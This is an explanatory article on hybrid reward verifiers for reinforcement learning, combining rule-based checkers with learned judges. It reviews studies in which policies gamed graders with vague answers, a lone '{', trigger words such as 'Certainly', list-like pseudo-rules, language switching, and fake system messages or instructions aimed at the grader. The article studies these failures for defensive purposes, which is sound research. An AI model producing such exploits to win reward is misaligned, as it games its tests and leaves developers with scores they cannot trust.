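# Hybrid verifiers: combining rule-based checks with learned judges against surface imitation

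## What surface imitation is, and what rules and judges each miss

A hybrid verifier grades a language model's answers during training by combining a fixed program with a second model that acts as judge. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that scored well. The model in training is called the policy, and whatever assigns the scores is the verifier. Some verifiers are rule-based checks, which are deterministic programs that, for example, compare the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key or run code against a set of tests. Others are learned judges, which are models that read a response and score it. Both kinds make mistakes, and when a verifier wrongly accepts a response, training reinforces it.

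### The training loop

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and their effects on training. They credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularising the combination of automatically checked rewards and an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used to train most open reasoning models.

One round of it goes like this. The policy receives a prompt and samples a group of responses. The verifier gives each response a reward, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. GRPO then compares each response with the others in its group:

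A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and A_i is its advantage. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group has four responses to an arithmetic problem and only the first is correct. A faultless verifier gives the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. If the verifier wrongly accepts the second response as well, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training now reinforces the second response as strongly as the correct one instead of discouraging it, and the correct response's advantage has fallen by about two fifths. If the verifier accepts all four, every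 advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi point out, and that includes its errors.

### Surface imitation and reward hacking

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (GLM-V Team, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2025) reports examples of surface imitation from training models to reason about images and text. In pilot runs with a carelessly designed verifier, after more than 500 training iterations, the model answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it gave "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some learned judges gave these answers high rewards.

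The first reply is phrased as an answer and includes a claim that it is correct, but it contains no count. The second may well be true, but it is no use to anyone who wanted the speed. Both are examples of surface imitation, in which a response has the outward features of a good answer (format, tone, length, claims of correctness) without the property those features normally indicate.

Surface imitation is one form of reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as a gap between two functions, the true objective that developers care about and the proxy reward that the verifier computes. Hacking occurs when training makes a model more likely to produce responses that score high on the proxy and lower on the true objective. A coding model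 that overwrites its own test files also hacks the reward, but it does so by tampering with the grader's surroundings, whereas surface imitation works only through the text of the response. Wang and colleagues argue that surface imitation is common because length, politeness and tidy formatting tend to accompany good answers, so the judge learns to score them highly, and producing them is easier than reasoning better.

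Surface imitation can be subtler than the counting answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school maths problems using the models' own verdicts as the reward, with no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. The policy had learned to write plausible wrong answers, and Zhou argues that a judge without a reference answer measures plausibility. The experiment is a severe case because it suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed one minus accuracy, so a policy that solves most of its problems has far less room for this kind of failure.

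None of this requires anything like intent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make a rare evaluator error common, whether or not the policy represents the evaluator's weakness. A weak verifier can also harm training in domains it doesn't score. In another run, the GLM-V Team combined a carefully tuned verifier for science and maths problems with a poor one for questions about several images. The policy found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the poor verifier. After step 150, the reward on science and maths stopped growing, and benchmark scores in those subjects dropped sharply.

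### Which way verifiers err

A verifier can accept a bad response, which is a false positive, or reject a good one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good responses that it rejects. Recall is the share of good responses that it accepts, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are good.

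Precision depends on the policy as well as on the verifier, so it can rise even when the verifier has not improved. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy gets 200 problems out of 1,000 right, the judge accepts 180 correct responses and 80 wrong ones, for a precision of 69%. If the policy gets 800 right, the same judge accepts 720 correct responses and 20 wrong ones, for a precision of 97%.

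Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A wrong answer rarely matches the key by accident, but a right answer can be written in more ways than a programmer thought to list. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give as examples an angle written as 0.5π where the key has 90°, and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". The maths checkers they tested had precision above 99% but average recall of 86%.

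Learned judges handle such variety better, but their usual fault is accepting wrong answers. A generative judge writes text, often a chain of reasoning, before it reaches a decision, while a discriminative judge outputs the decision directly. Huang and colleagues found generative judges much easier to fool, in some cases with an answer consisting of a single bracket, and they offer two reasons. First, a response can steer the text that a generative judge writes before its verdict. For example, an answer that opens by saying it is correct can sway the reasoning that follows. Second, training on correct-or-incorrect labels teaches a discriminative judge to disregard stylistic detail, whereas a model trained to produce free text may learn accidental links between style and quality.

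Neither tendency always holds. The table compares the usual pattern with two reward models whose error rates *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimated. Reward models are learned judges that output a continuous score, usually after training on human or AI preferences.

| Verifier | Test problems | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Reported by |
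|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model) | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data (reward model) | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | El Mansouri and colleagues |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects two in five correct responses and accepts only 2% of wrong ones, as one would expect of a rule. The 2% figure deserves some caution because, according to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answers in that test were synthetic corruptions, and a policy in training may produce more persuasive ones.

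A rule-based check that tests a stand-in for the desired property can accept answers that lack the property itself. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker, a deterministic program, applies the submitted rule to the given trains and confirms that it labels them correctly. A bare list of the eastbound trains passes this check without containing any rule, and GPT-5-mini submitted such lists. GPT-5 submitted a surface imitation of a rule, a formula that had the syntax of a general rule but named individual cars one by one, and the checker accepted it.

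For GPT-5-mini, the number of these shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The comparison models, which had not gone through reinforcement learning with this type of reward, produced none. Since the model families differ in many other ways, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the verifier. The copy trained with the weak check developed the shortcut. The other copy did not develop it when trained with a check that first renamed every train and car, so that a list of names no longer fitted.

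Tests for computer programs behave like the train checker because they check only a sample of a program's behaviour. In one study in the survey, expanding a standard set of coding tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success by up to 29%. Test suites can also reject correct programs. When language models wrote repairs for leaky tests, 62% of the repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

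### Errors a policy can learn

Whether a verifier's errors are random or systematic turns out to matter more than how often they occur. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that is independent of the question and the response, given whether the response is correct. A systematic error depends on a feature of the verifier's input, such as a keyword, a format or a language.

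Random errors weaken the training signal without bending it. Correct responses earn on average one minus the false-negative rate, and wrong responses earn the false-positive rate. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so what counts is the difference:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

As long as J is above zero, correct responses earn more reward on average than incorrect ones, so the policy still improves, but more slowly. No wording or format makes a mistaken pass more likely, so the policy has no pattern of errors to exploit. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, and in another study, flipping the verdicts on just 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

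A policy can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors. For example, a judge might accept every wrong response that opens with "Certainly" and reject all other wrong responses. If 1% of wrong responses open that way before training, the false-positive rate measured then is 1%. Each of those responses receives full reward, so the opener becomes more common during training. Once half of the wrong responses have it, the false-positive rate is 50%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

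Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add decimal numbers, using a correct checker that they had altered to also accept any response containing a chosen word. They also tracked the oracle reward, a trusted score not used in training. By the survey's figures, accuracy reached 85.6% with the unaltered checker. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy mostly kept its arithmetic and put the word in front, and once the checker accepted nearly every response, there was little left to learn from. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy wrote Python-like code followed by supposed program output containing a made-up number.

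Responses with "Certainly" tended to be better than average, while responses that used Python tended to be worse, so rewarding Python use drove out real calculation. The starting error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth, training plateaued. When the researchers allowed errors on only one side, halving the accepted range, the checker made strictly fewer mistakes but the policy ended up worse.

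Systematic false negatives did less harm in these experiments because a policy can usually find a way around them. When a checker rejected everything in English, one model switched to Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But a model cannot avoid a rejection that depends on which country the question is about, so it stops answering such questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". Twelve of the 750 training questions asked for capitals of former states that the model knew. When the grader rejected answers to those twelve instead of accepting them, with nothing else changed, a Llama model went from declining 5% of questions about the capitals of other former states to declining 90%.

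Across 814 training runs, Yue and Vance also measured how much of a grading error's effect on training questions carries over to new ones. When a hash function, which assigns arbitrary numbers to text, determined which wrong answers were rewarded, the policy memorised many of them one at a time, but the carry-over was only 0.01. The carry-over was 0.67 for a grader that rewarded long wrong answers, and between 0.77 and 0.87 for rejections that fell on recognisable types of question. The policy can therefore learn arbitrary errors on individual questions, but it carries an error over to new questions only when the error follows a visible feature.

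*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested the same idea with the error rate held constant. It used a tiny model and single-digit multiplication, which made it possible to compute the probability of every possible answer. On each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer. When that answer differed from problem to problem, wrong answers ended up with 2.5% of the rewarded probability, down from about 13% before training. When it was the same on all 64, they ended up with 16%. Runs in the same-answer condition ranged from 2% to 56%, so the rise above the starting level is uncertain, but the difference between the two conditions is not. All the problems share one set of parameters, so accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. A confident tone or stock opening that a judge accepts on every question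 is therefore close to the worst case.

Gupta and Joshi reach the same view from the wider literature, that the structure of errors determines the kind of outcome training has and their rate determines how much harm they do within that kind. The evidence is narrow for so many studies, since 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical. It does show how little we can learn from a summary figure such as J. The judge in the table that accepts a third of all wrong answers has a J of 0.50, close to the 0.59 of AceMath-7B-RM, which accepts one in fifty. J also doesn't measure whether the wrong answers that get through have something in common.

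An answer-matching rule rejects some good responses because of how they look, and a generative judge accepts some bad ones for the same reason. Combining them might therefore correct some of each one's errors. But training reinforces any feature that earns reward from either checker, so it is unclear whether the two can still compensate for each other's errors when a model is optimized against both.

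## Ways to connect a rule and a judge, and what each does to errors

There are five basic ways to connect a rule-based check to a learned judge. The combination can accept a response if either checker accepts it, or only if both do. It can take a weighted sum of the two results. It can route each prompt to one checker, for example sending numerical questions to the rule and essay questions to the judge. Or it can alternate, with the rule grading some training steps and the judge grading the others. The same rule and judge can make very different mistakes depending on how they are connected.

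### Error rates on a fixed set of responses

Doctors have long used the "either" and "both" rules to combine the results of imperfect tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives their nicknames, "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

The algebra is elementary. Let f₁ and f₂ be the false-positive rates of the rule and the judge, and t₁ and t₂ their recalls. Assume that they err independently, so that once we know whether a response is correct, the rule's verdict tells us nothing more about the judge's. "Both" accepts a response only when each checker accepts it, so the acceptance probabilities multiply. "Either" rejects a response only when each checker rejects it, so the rejection probabilities multiply:

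Both: false-positive rate = f₁f₂, recall = t₁t₂

Either: false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), recall = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)

This example uses a rule with a 1% false-positive rate and 86% recall, and a judge with a 5% false-positive rate and 90% recall. The rule's recall is the average that Huang and colleagues measured for maths checkers, and the other three figures are illustrative. The last column gives J, the factor from the previous section, which equals recall minus the false-positive rate.

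| Connection | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 1% | 86% | 0.85 |
| Judge alone | 5% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Either | 5.95% | 98.6% | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.05% | 77.4% | 0.77 |
| Half of the prompts, or half of the steps, to each | 3% | 88% | 0.85 |

If the policy answers 200 of 1,000 problems correctly, "either" accepts 197 correct responses and 48 wrong ones. "Both" accepts 155 correct responses and, on average, less than one wrong one.

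Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show that running tests in sequence gives the same error rates with fewer tests. If the rule runs first, "either" needs the judge only for the 820 of the 1,000 responses here that the rule rejects. Huang and colleagues used this design, called a cascade. "Both" needs the judge only for the 180 responses that the rule accepts.

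Independence is a strong assumption, however. Without it, "both" could accept anywhere from 0% to 1% of wrong responses, since it can never accept more than the stricter checker does. The true figure could therefore be twenty times the 0.05% in the table. The rate for "either" depends less on the assumption, with a range of 5% to 6%. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that "both" does worse when the two tests tend to pass the same wrong cases, and "either" does worse when they tend to miss the same right ones.

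Real verifiers tend to miss the same correct answers, because those that a rule rejects are often awkward to check. The best untrained judge that Huang and colleagues tested recognised only 59% of the correct answers that the rule had missed. If the judge recognises 59% of those answers instead of 90%, the recall of "either" falls from 98.6% to 94.3%.

### What J predicts

For random errors, J is the average difference in reward between a correct response and a wrong one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find in *Rate or Fate?* that the expected gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is J divided by that standard deviation. The policy therefore improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

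They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% with J at 0.7, and 13.4% with J at zero. With J at −0.1, where wrong programs passed more often than correct ones, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

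Even for random errors, accuracy doesn't depend entirely on J. At a J of 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. In Rad and colleagues' theory, noise only delays training and leaves the endpoint unchanged, but their runs were too short to confirm this. Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that with this penalty, noisy rewards lead to strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts.

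Going by J alone, a developer should choose "either". There is a simple trade-off behind the table. A response that both checkers accept counts under both connections, while a response that only one accepts counts only under "either". Hence

J(either) + J(both) = J(rule) + J(judge)

whether or not the errors are independent. Whatever "either" gains over the average of the two checkers, "both" loses.

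But the prediction assumes that error rates don't depend on what the response says. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption and gives phrases that raise the chance of a false positive as an example of how it can fail.

### When the policy repeats the error that pays

Once a policy learns to exploit a systematic error, the rates in the table no longer apply. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured how often several judges accept meaningless strings as answers to 471 maths problems. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted a lone "{" on 63% of them. Suppose we combine this judge with a rule that looks for a matching answer and never accepts "{". A policy that always writes "{" is then rewarded on 63% of problems under "either" and on none under "both". The false-positive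 rate of "either" rises to 63% from the table's 5.95%, which applied to the wrong responses the policy used to write.

J doesn't raise the alarm. With a recall of 98.6% and a false-positive rate of 63%, it is still 0.36, which predicts slower progress and nothing worse. The trouble is that J compares correct responses with wrong ones, and a policy can't produce correct responses at will. What it can do is attempt the problem or write "{". If it solves a share s of its attempts, and its failed attempts pass at the old rate of 5.95%, an attempt earns on average

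0.0595 + 0.9265s

This exceeds 0.63 only if s is above about 62%, so on harder problems "{" gets more reward than an honest attempt. The calculation is simple and ignores GRPO's normalisation, but it fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited judges only on hard problems. Under "both", "{" gets no reward and an honest attempt always gets more.

In general, a pattern earns at least as much under "either" as it does from the more lenient checker, and at most as much under "both" as it does from the stricter one. So "either" keeps every loophole of both parts. "Both" closes a loophole only if one of the parts rejects it. For example, a program that simply stores the expected outputs of the visible tests passes those tests, and if its author adds tidy comments, it may also pass a judge that rewards neat code. "Both" would accept it. The price of the loopholes that "both" does close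 is recall, since it rejects 22.6% of correct responses in our example, against 14% for the rule alone. (Whether a policy finds an open loophole also depends on how often it produces the pattern to begin with, which a later section takes up.)

Routing gives no such protection. All the responses in a GRPO group answer the same prompt, so the same checker grades them all. On prompts that go to the judge, training works exactly as if the judge were alone, and the response "{" is rewarded 63% of the time. The damage can also spread to other subjects, as it did in the GLM-V Team's run.

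Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when a fixed verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. J is necessarily positive in this setting. Even so, they derive conditions under which reward rises while accuracy falls, and they observed this in a language model. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let the vectors g_C, g_E and g_R describe how changes to the model's parameters raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Then q grows exactly when

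(g_E − g_C) · (g_C − g_R) + q |g_E − g_C|² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. The second term is never negative. It increases with q if the vectors are held fixed, so accepted errors can speed up their own growth.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't reveal these errors, because correct responses and incorrect responses that the verifier accepts receive the same reward. Recording the rule's and the judge's verdicts separately helps a little, since a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. But it doesn't show which one, and there is no disagreement when both accept a wrong answer.

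### Weighted sums and products

In a weighted sum, a good score from one checker can make up for a bad score from the other. Suppose the rule contributes 1 or 0 with weight w, and the judge contributes a score between 0 and 1 with weight 1 − w. A plain correct answer with a judge score of p earns w + (1 − w)p. A stylish wrong answer with a judge score of s earns (1 − w)s. By elementary algebra, the wrong answer comes out ahead when

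s − p > w / (1 − w)

With the rule's weight w at 0.3, a wrong answer wins only if the judge scores it more than 0.43 above the correct one. For example, if the judge gives the wrong answer 0.9 and the correct one 0.4, their combined scores are 0.63 and 0.58. With w at 0.5 or more, the wrong answer can't win, because the judge's scores can't differ by more than 1. It can still win if the judge is a reward model with no upper limit on its scores.

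A large weight on the rule isn't a complete solution either. A correct answer that the rule rejects by mistake is rewarded only for its judge score. And when the rule rejects every answer in a group, GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight. Suppose w = 0.99 and four wrong answers have judge scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The first answer's reward is only 0.009 and the others' are 0.003, but after normalisation the first has an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct answer in the example at the start of the previous section. On problems that the policy can't yet solve, a 1% weight on style therefore trains style at full strength. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Noise-corrected GRPO* also analyses, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a small weight has a small effect.

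*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training with reinforcement learning, describes a reward of this kind for a tool-using agent. It added points for correctness and grounding and subtracted points for cost and redundancy. This encouraged better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone, but the agent earned grounding and efficiency points whether or not its answer was right.

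Multiplying the scores prevents a high judge score from offsetting a failed rule, because a rule score of 0 makes the product 0. *ToolRLA* (2026), which trains agents to call software tools, uses multiplication in the same way. A wrong tool name makes the correctness score 0 even if the parameters are good, whereas with a sum, good parameters could offset the wrong name.

A learned judge can also veto bad outputs that the program misses. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a verifier with a discriminator, a learned judge that compares the model's output with human demonstrations. On one coding task, hacked solutions easily passed the verifier but were easy for the discriminator to detect. These solutions still earned reward when the two scores were added, but their reward dropped to zero when the scores were multiplied. On a bug-fixing task, the choice between adding and multiplying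 made little difference.

Multiplying the two scores is in effect a graded version of "both", with the same weaknesses. A correct answer with a low judge score gets almost no reward, and any hack that scores well on both parts gets full reward.

### A controlled test with planted errors

The study by Egashira and colleagues from the previous section can be read as a test of "either" under ideal conditions. Their altered checker, which also accepted anything containing a chosen word, works like a faultless rule combined with a judge that has one loophole.

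The researchers chose decimal sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could control the checker's errors precisely and follow them through training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with an algorithm closely related to GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four responses to each. They then tested the models on 500 fresh questions. The table shows pass@1, the share of single attempts that were correct.

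| Error in the checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
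| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong responses at random lowered the Qwen model's score by 3.4 points. Accepting only wrong responses that contained "python" lowered it by 85 points and left the model far worse than before training. The "Certainly" model had kept most of its ability but had not become reliable. Given 16 attempts at each question, it solved 90% of them at least once, compared with 91% for the model with a faultless checker. The same pattern of plateaus and collapses appeared with two other training algorithms, across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

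To explain the difference between the words, Egashira and colleagues defined a pattern's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under the correct checker, of all responses that contain the pattern. A positive value means responses with the pattern tend to be better than the others in their group. They then trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, letting the checker accept any response that contained the phrase.

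The phrase "Reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of responses before training. The model ended up repeating the prompt, and its true reward fell to 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. Training eliminated it, and the model's true reward reached 0.89, about as good as with a clean checker. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because the model learned them along with correct reasoning. For example, "Add the first" appeared in 5.1% of responses, and the true reward ended at 0.72.

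A trigger can only affect training if the policy is also able to produce it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and its results resembled those with a clean checker.

The researchers also made the loopholes unreliable. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was long delayed but did not collapse completely. The Qwen model got worse at first and began to recover after about step 100. When "python" worked 50% of the time, neither model exploited it, and training was close to normal. Training also improved as the loopholes for "Certainly" and near-miss answers became less reliable.

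Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the low conditional advantage of "python". The break-even calculation above suggests how this might work. Responses with "python" were almost always wrong, so they were rewarded about as often as the loophole worked, while an honest attempt is rewarded as often as it is correct. If the loophole works 50% of the time, honest attempts are rewarded more often once their accuracy passes 50%. If it works 80% of the time, their accuracy has to pass 80%, which both models could manage with a clean checker. If it always works, honest attempts can never be rewarded more often. If this explanation is right, a second checker can be useful in a "both" combination even if it catches a given trick only half the time. Egashira and colleagues didn't test the explanation, though, and it may not apply to tricks like "Certainly" that a model can add to a correct answer.

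Combining errors gave less predictable results. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly" but rejected everything in English, and the rejection took priority. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, so it stopped writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. The OLMo model collapsed completely under the same checker.

Finally, Egashira and colleagues tested alternation by replacing the faulty checker with the correct one at regular intervals. For errors that caused a plateau, using the correct checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", that schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required the correct checker on every second step. "Python" is then rewarded about half the time, like the loophole that worked at 50%.

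Alternation usually didn't remove the trigger. The policy learned to include it in responses that also contained correct reasoning, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. Once that checker accepted everything, the policy learned only from the steps scored by the correct checker. An ordinary hybrid would score those steps with a rule instead, and if the rule rejected, say, 14% of correct answers, the policy would learn its mistakes too.

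## A rule first, then a judge for what the rule rejects

The most common hybrid in mathematical training is a cascade, which runs the rule first and accepts a response if either the rule or the judge does. A program extracts the final answer from the response, usually from a marked box, and compares it with the answer key. If the two match, the response gets a reward of 1 and grading stops. Otherwise, a judge decides whether they are equivalent and gives the response a 1 or a 0.

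The judge can therefore change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse, so bad answers that the rule accepts still score 1. Developers add it to recover correct answers that the rule rejects, not to catch surface imitation.

In GRPO, it can matter a great deal when the judge recovers a correct answer that the rule rejected. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem and only one is correct, in a form the rule doesn't recognise. The rule rejects all eight, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. If the judge accepts only the correct response, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. This is fairly common. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a widely used rule-based checker with language-model annotators during training. Early on, the checker found no correct response to about 50% of the prompts, while the annotators found none for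 only 35%.

### What the rule misses

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematical datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

They ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of a strong reasoning model. All three had the high precision mentioned earlier, but the 86% average recall is only for the simplest, which mainly compares strings. The other two can also interpret mathematical notation, and they averaged 92% and 93%. They can still fail to recognize equivalent formulas. One problem was to find the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The answer key had C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four of the n corners, and the model's answer was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The two are equal, but the checker rejected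 the model's answer.

Recall also falls as the policy gets stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that rules often misjudge answers to the more complex problems, which only strong models can solve. A rule that works well early in training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves. The rules did much worse outside mathematics, with recall between 35% and 58% on a dataset that includes physics and finance questions.

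Xu and colleagues measured how many of a rule's rejections were mistakes. They collected 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer but failed the check. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and the researchers inspected 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were correct. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer key or the response. In one case, the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd".

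### What the judge adds

Huang and colleagues' first cascade combined the HuggingFace checker, also known as Math-Verify, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a judge. On the static test, the rule alone accepted 92.9% of correct answers, averaged over the four datasets. The judge alone accepted only 76%, since small models can overthink easy cases. The cascade accepted 95.7%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, fell from 99.5% to 98.0%.

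They then trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, using 1,024 prompts per iteration and eight responses per prompt. Its average score on six mathematical benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with the rule alone, and 57.3 after training with the cascade. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, where the score rose from 15.3 to 20.4. Training longer with the rule alone did not close the gap. The judge added 25.7% to the training time, largely because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

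TinyV, the judge that Xu and colleagues built, needs much less compute. It is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned on 159,000 answers, half of them correct, and it outputs only "True" or "False". In a cascade, it added about 6% to the time for each training step. A version that reasoned before answering gave similar results, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

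With TinyV, two Qwen models scored 2.6 and 2.8 points higher than with the rule alone, averaged over four benchmarks. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions on which the rule had wrongly rejected at least one answer. Qwen2.5-7B's score on it rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three benchmarks, its average rose by only 0.2 points and the second model's by 1.6. Language models graded HardVerify-Math, but the rule graded the other three and may have hidden some of the improvement there. Still, these results are better evidence that TinyV helps with answers that are hard to check than that it improves mathematical ability in general.

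### How a better judge made training worse

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve their judge. They collected answers to 1,000 problems, had GPT-4o label them, and sampled eight verdicts on each answer from the small judge. They then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 of the verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o, producing R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. On answers that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

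Training with the new judge went normally for about 450 iterations, and then the training reward rose sharply. At each checkpoint, the researchers had also computed an oracle reward by having GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training prompts. The oracle reward did not rise with the training reward, and it fell steeply towards the end. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed. The policy had largely stopped answering the problems and was writing either a single "{" or a long string of random characters. The run's best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the 55.0 for the rule alone, and that score does not reflect the collapse.

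The same thing happened on two other datasets. On a second collection of maths problems, the two rewards diverged around step 400, and the best score was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rule alone. On the science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. The model then scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly below its 36.4% before training. Training with the rule alone raised the score to 41.4%.

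The judge's transcripts show two different failures. In one, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy had written "{". The judge treated this as {0.3}, a set containing only the correct number, and argued that the set is equivalent to the number. In the other, the policy had written a string of random characters. The judge copied the string into its reasoning and declared the answers equivalent without comparing them.

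The rule rejects "{" every time, but this gave no protection. A cascade accepts an answer if either the rule or the judge accepts it, so it keeps all of the judge's loopholes. The rule's 99% precision applies only to answers that the rule accepts.

The design also gives the judge's mistakes the most weight where its help is most valuable. In the example with eight responses, a correct answer that only the judge accepts gets an advantage of +2.65. If all eight responses are wrong and the judge accepts a lone "{", that response gets the same +2.65. With a rule alone rejecting all eight, the policy would have learned nothing from the group, which is better in this case.

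Xu and colleagues' models finished training without a collapse, but they generated only 480,000 responses (eight for each of 5,000 prompts, repeated 12 times). Huang and colleagues' policy had generated about 3.7 million by iteration 450. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Xu and colleagues also did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, so it is unknown whether a longer run with TinyV would avoid a collapse.

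### Testing judges with nonsense

To find out how widespread the weakness was, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of false answer and submitted them to 16 judges as answers to 471 problems. Two of the types, lone symbols and random characters, came from the failed training run. The others included fake system messages, instructions to the grader, single words such as "Correct", and explanations of why the answer is right that never state it.

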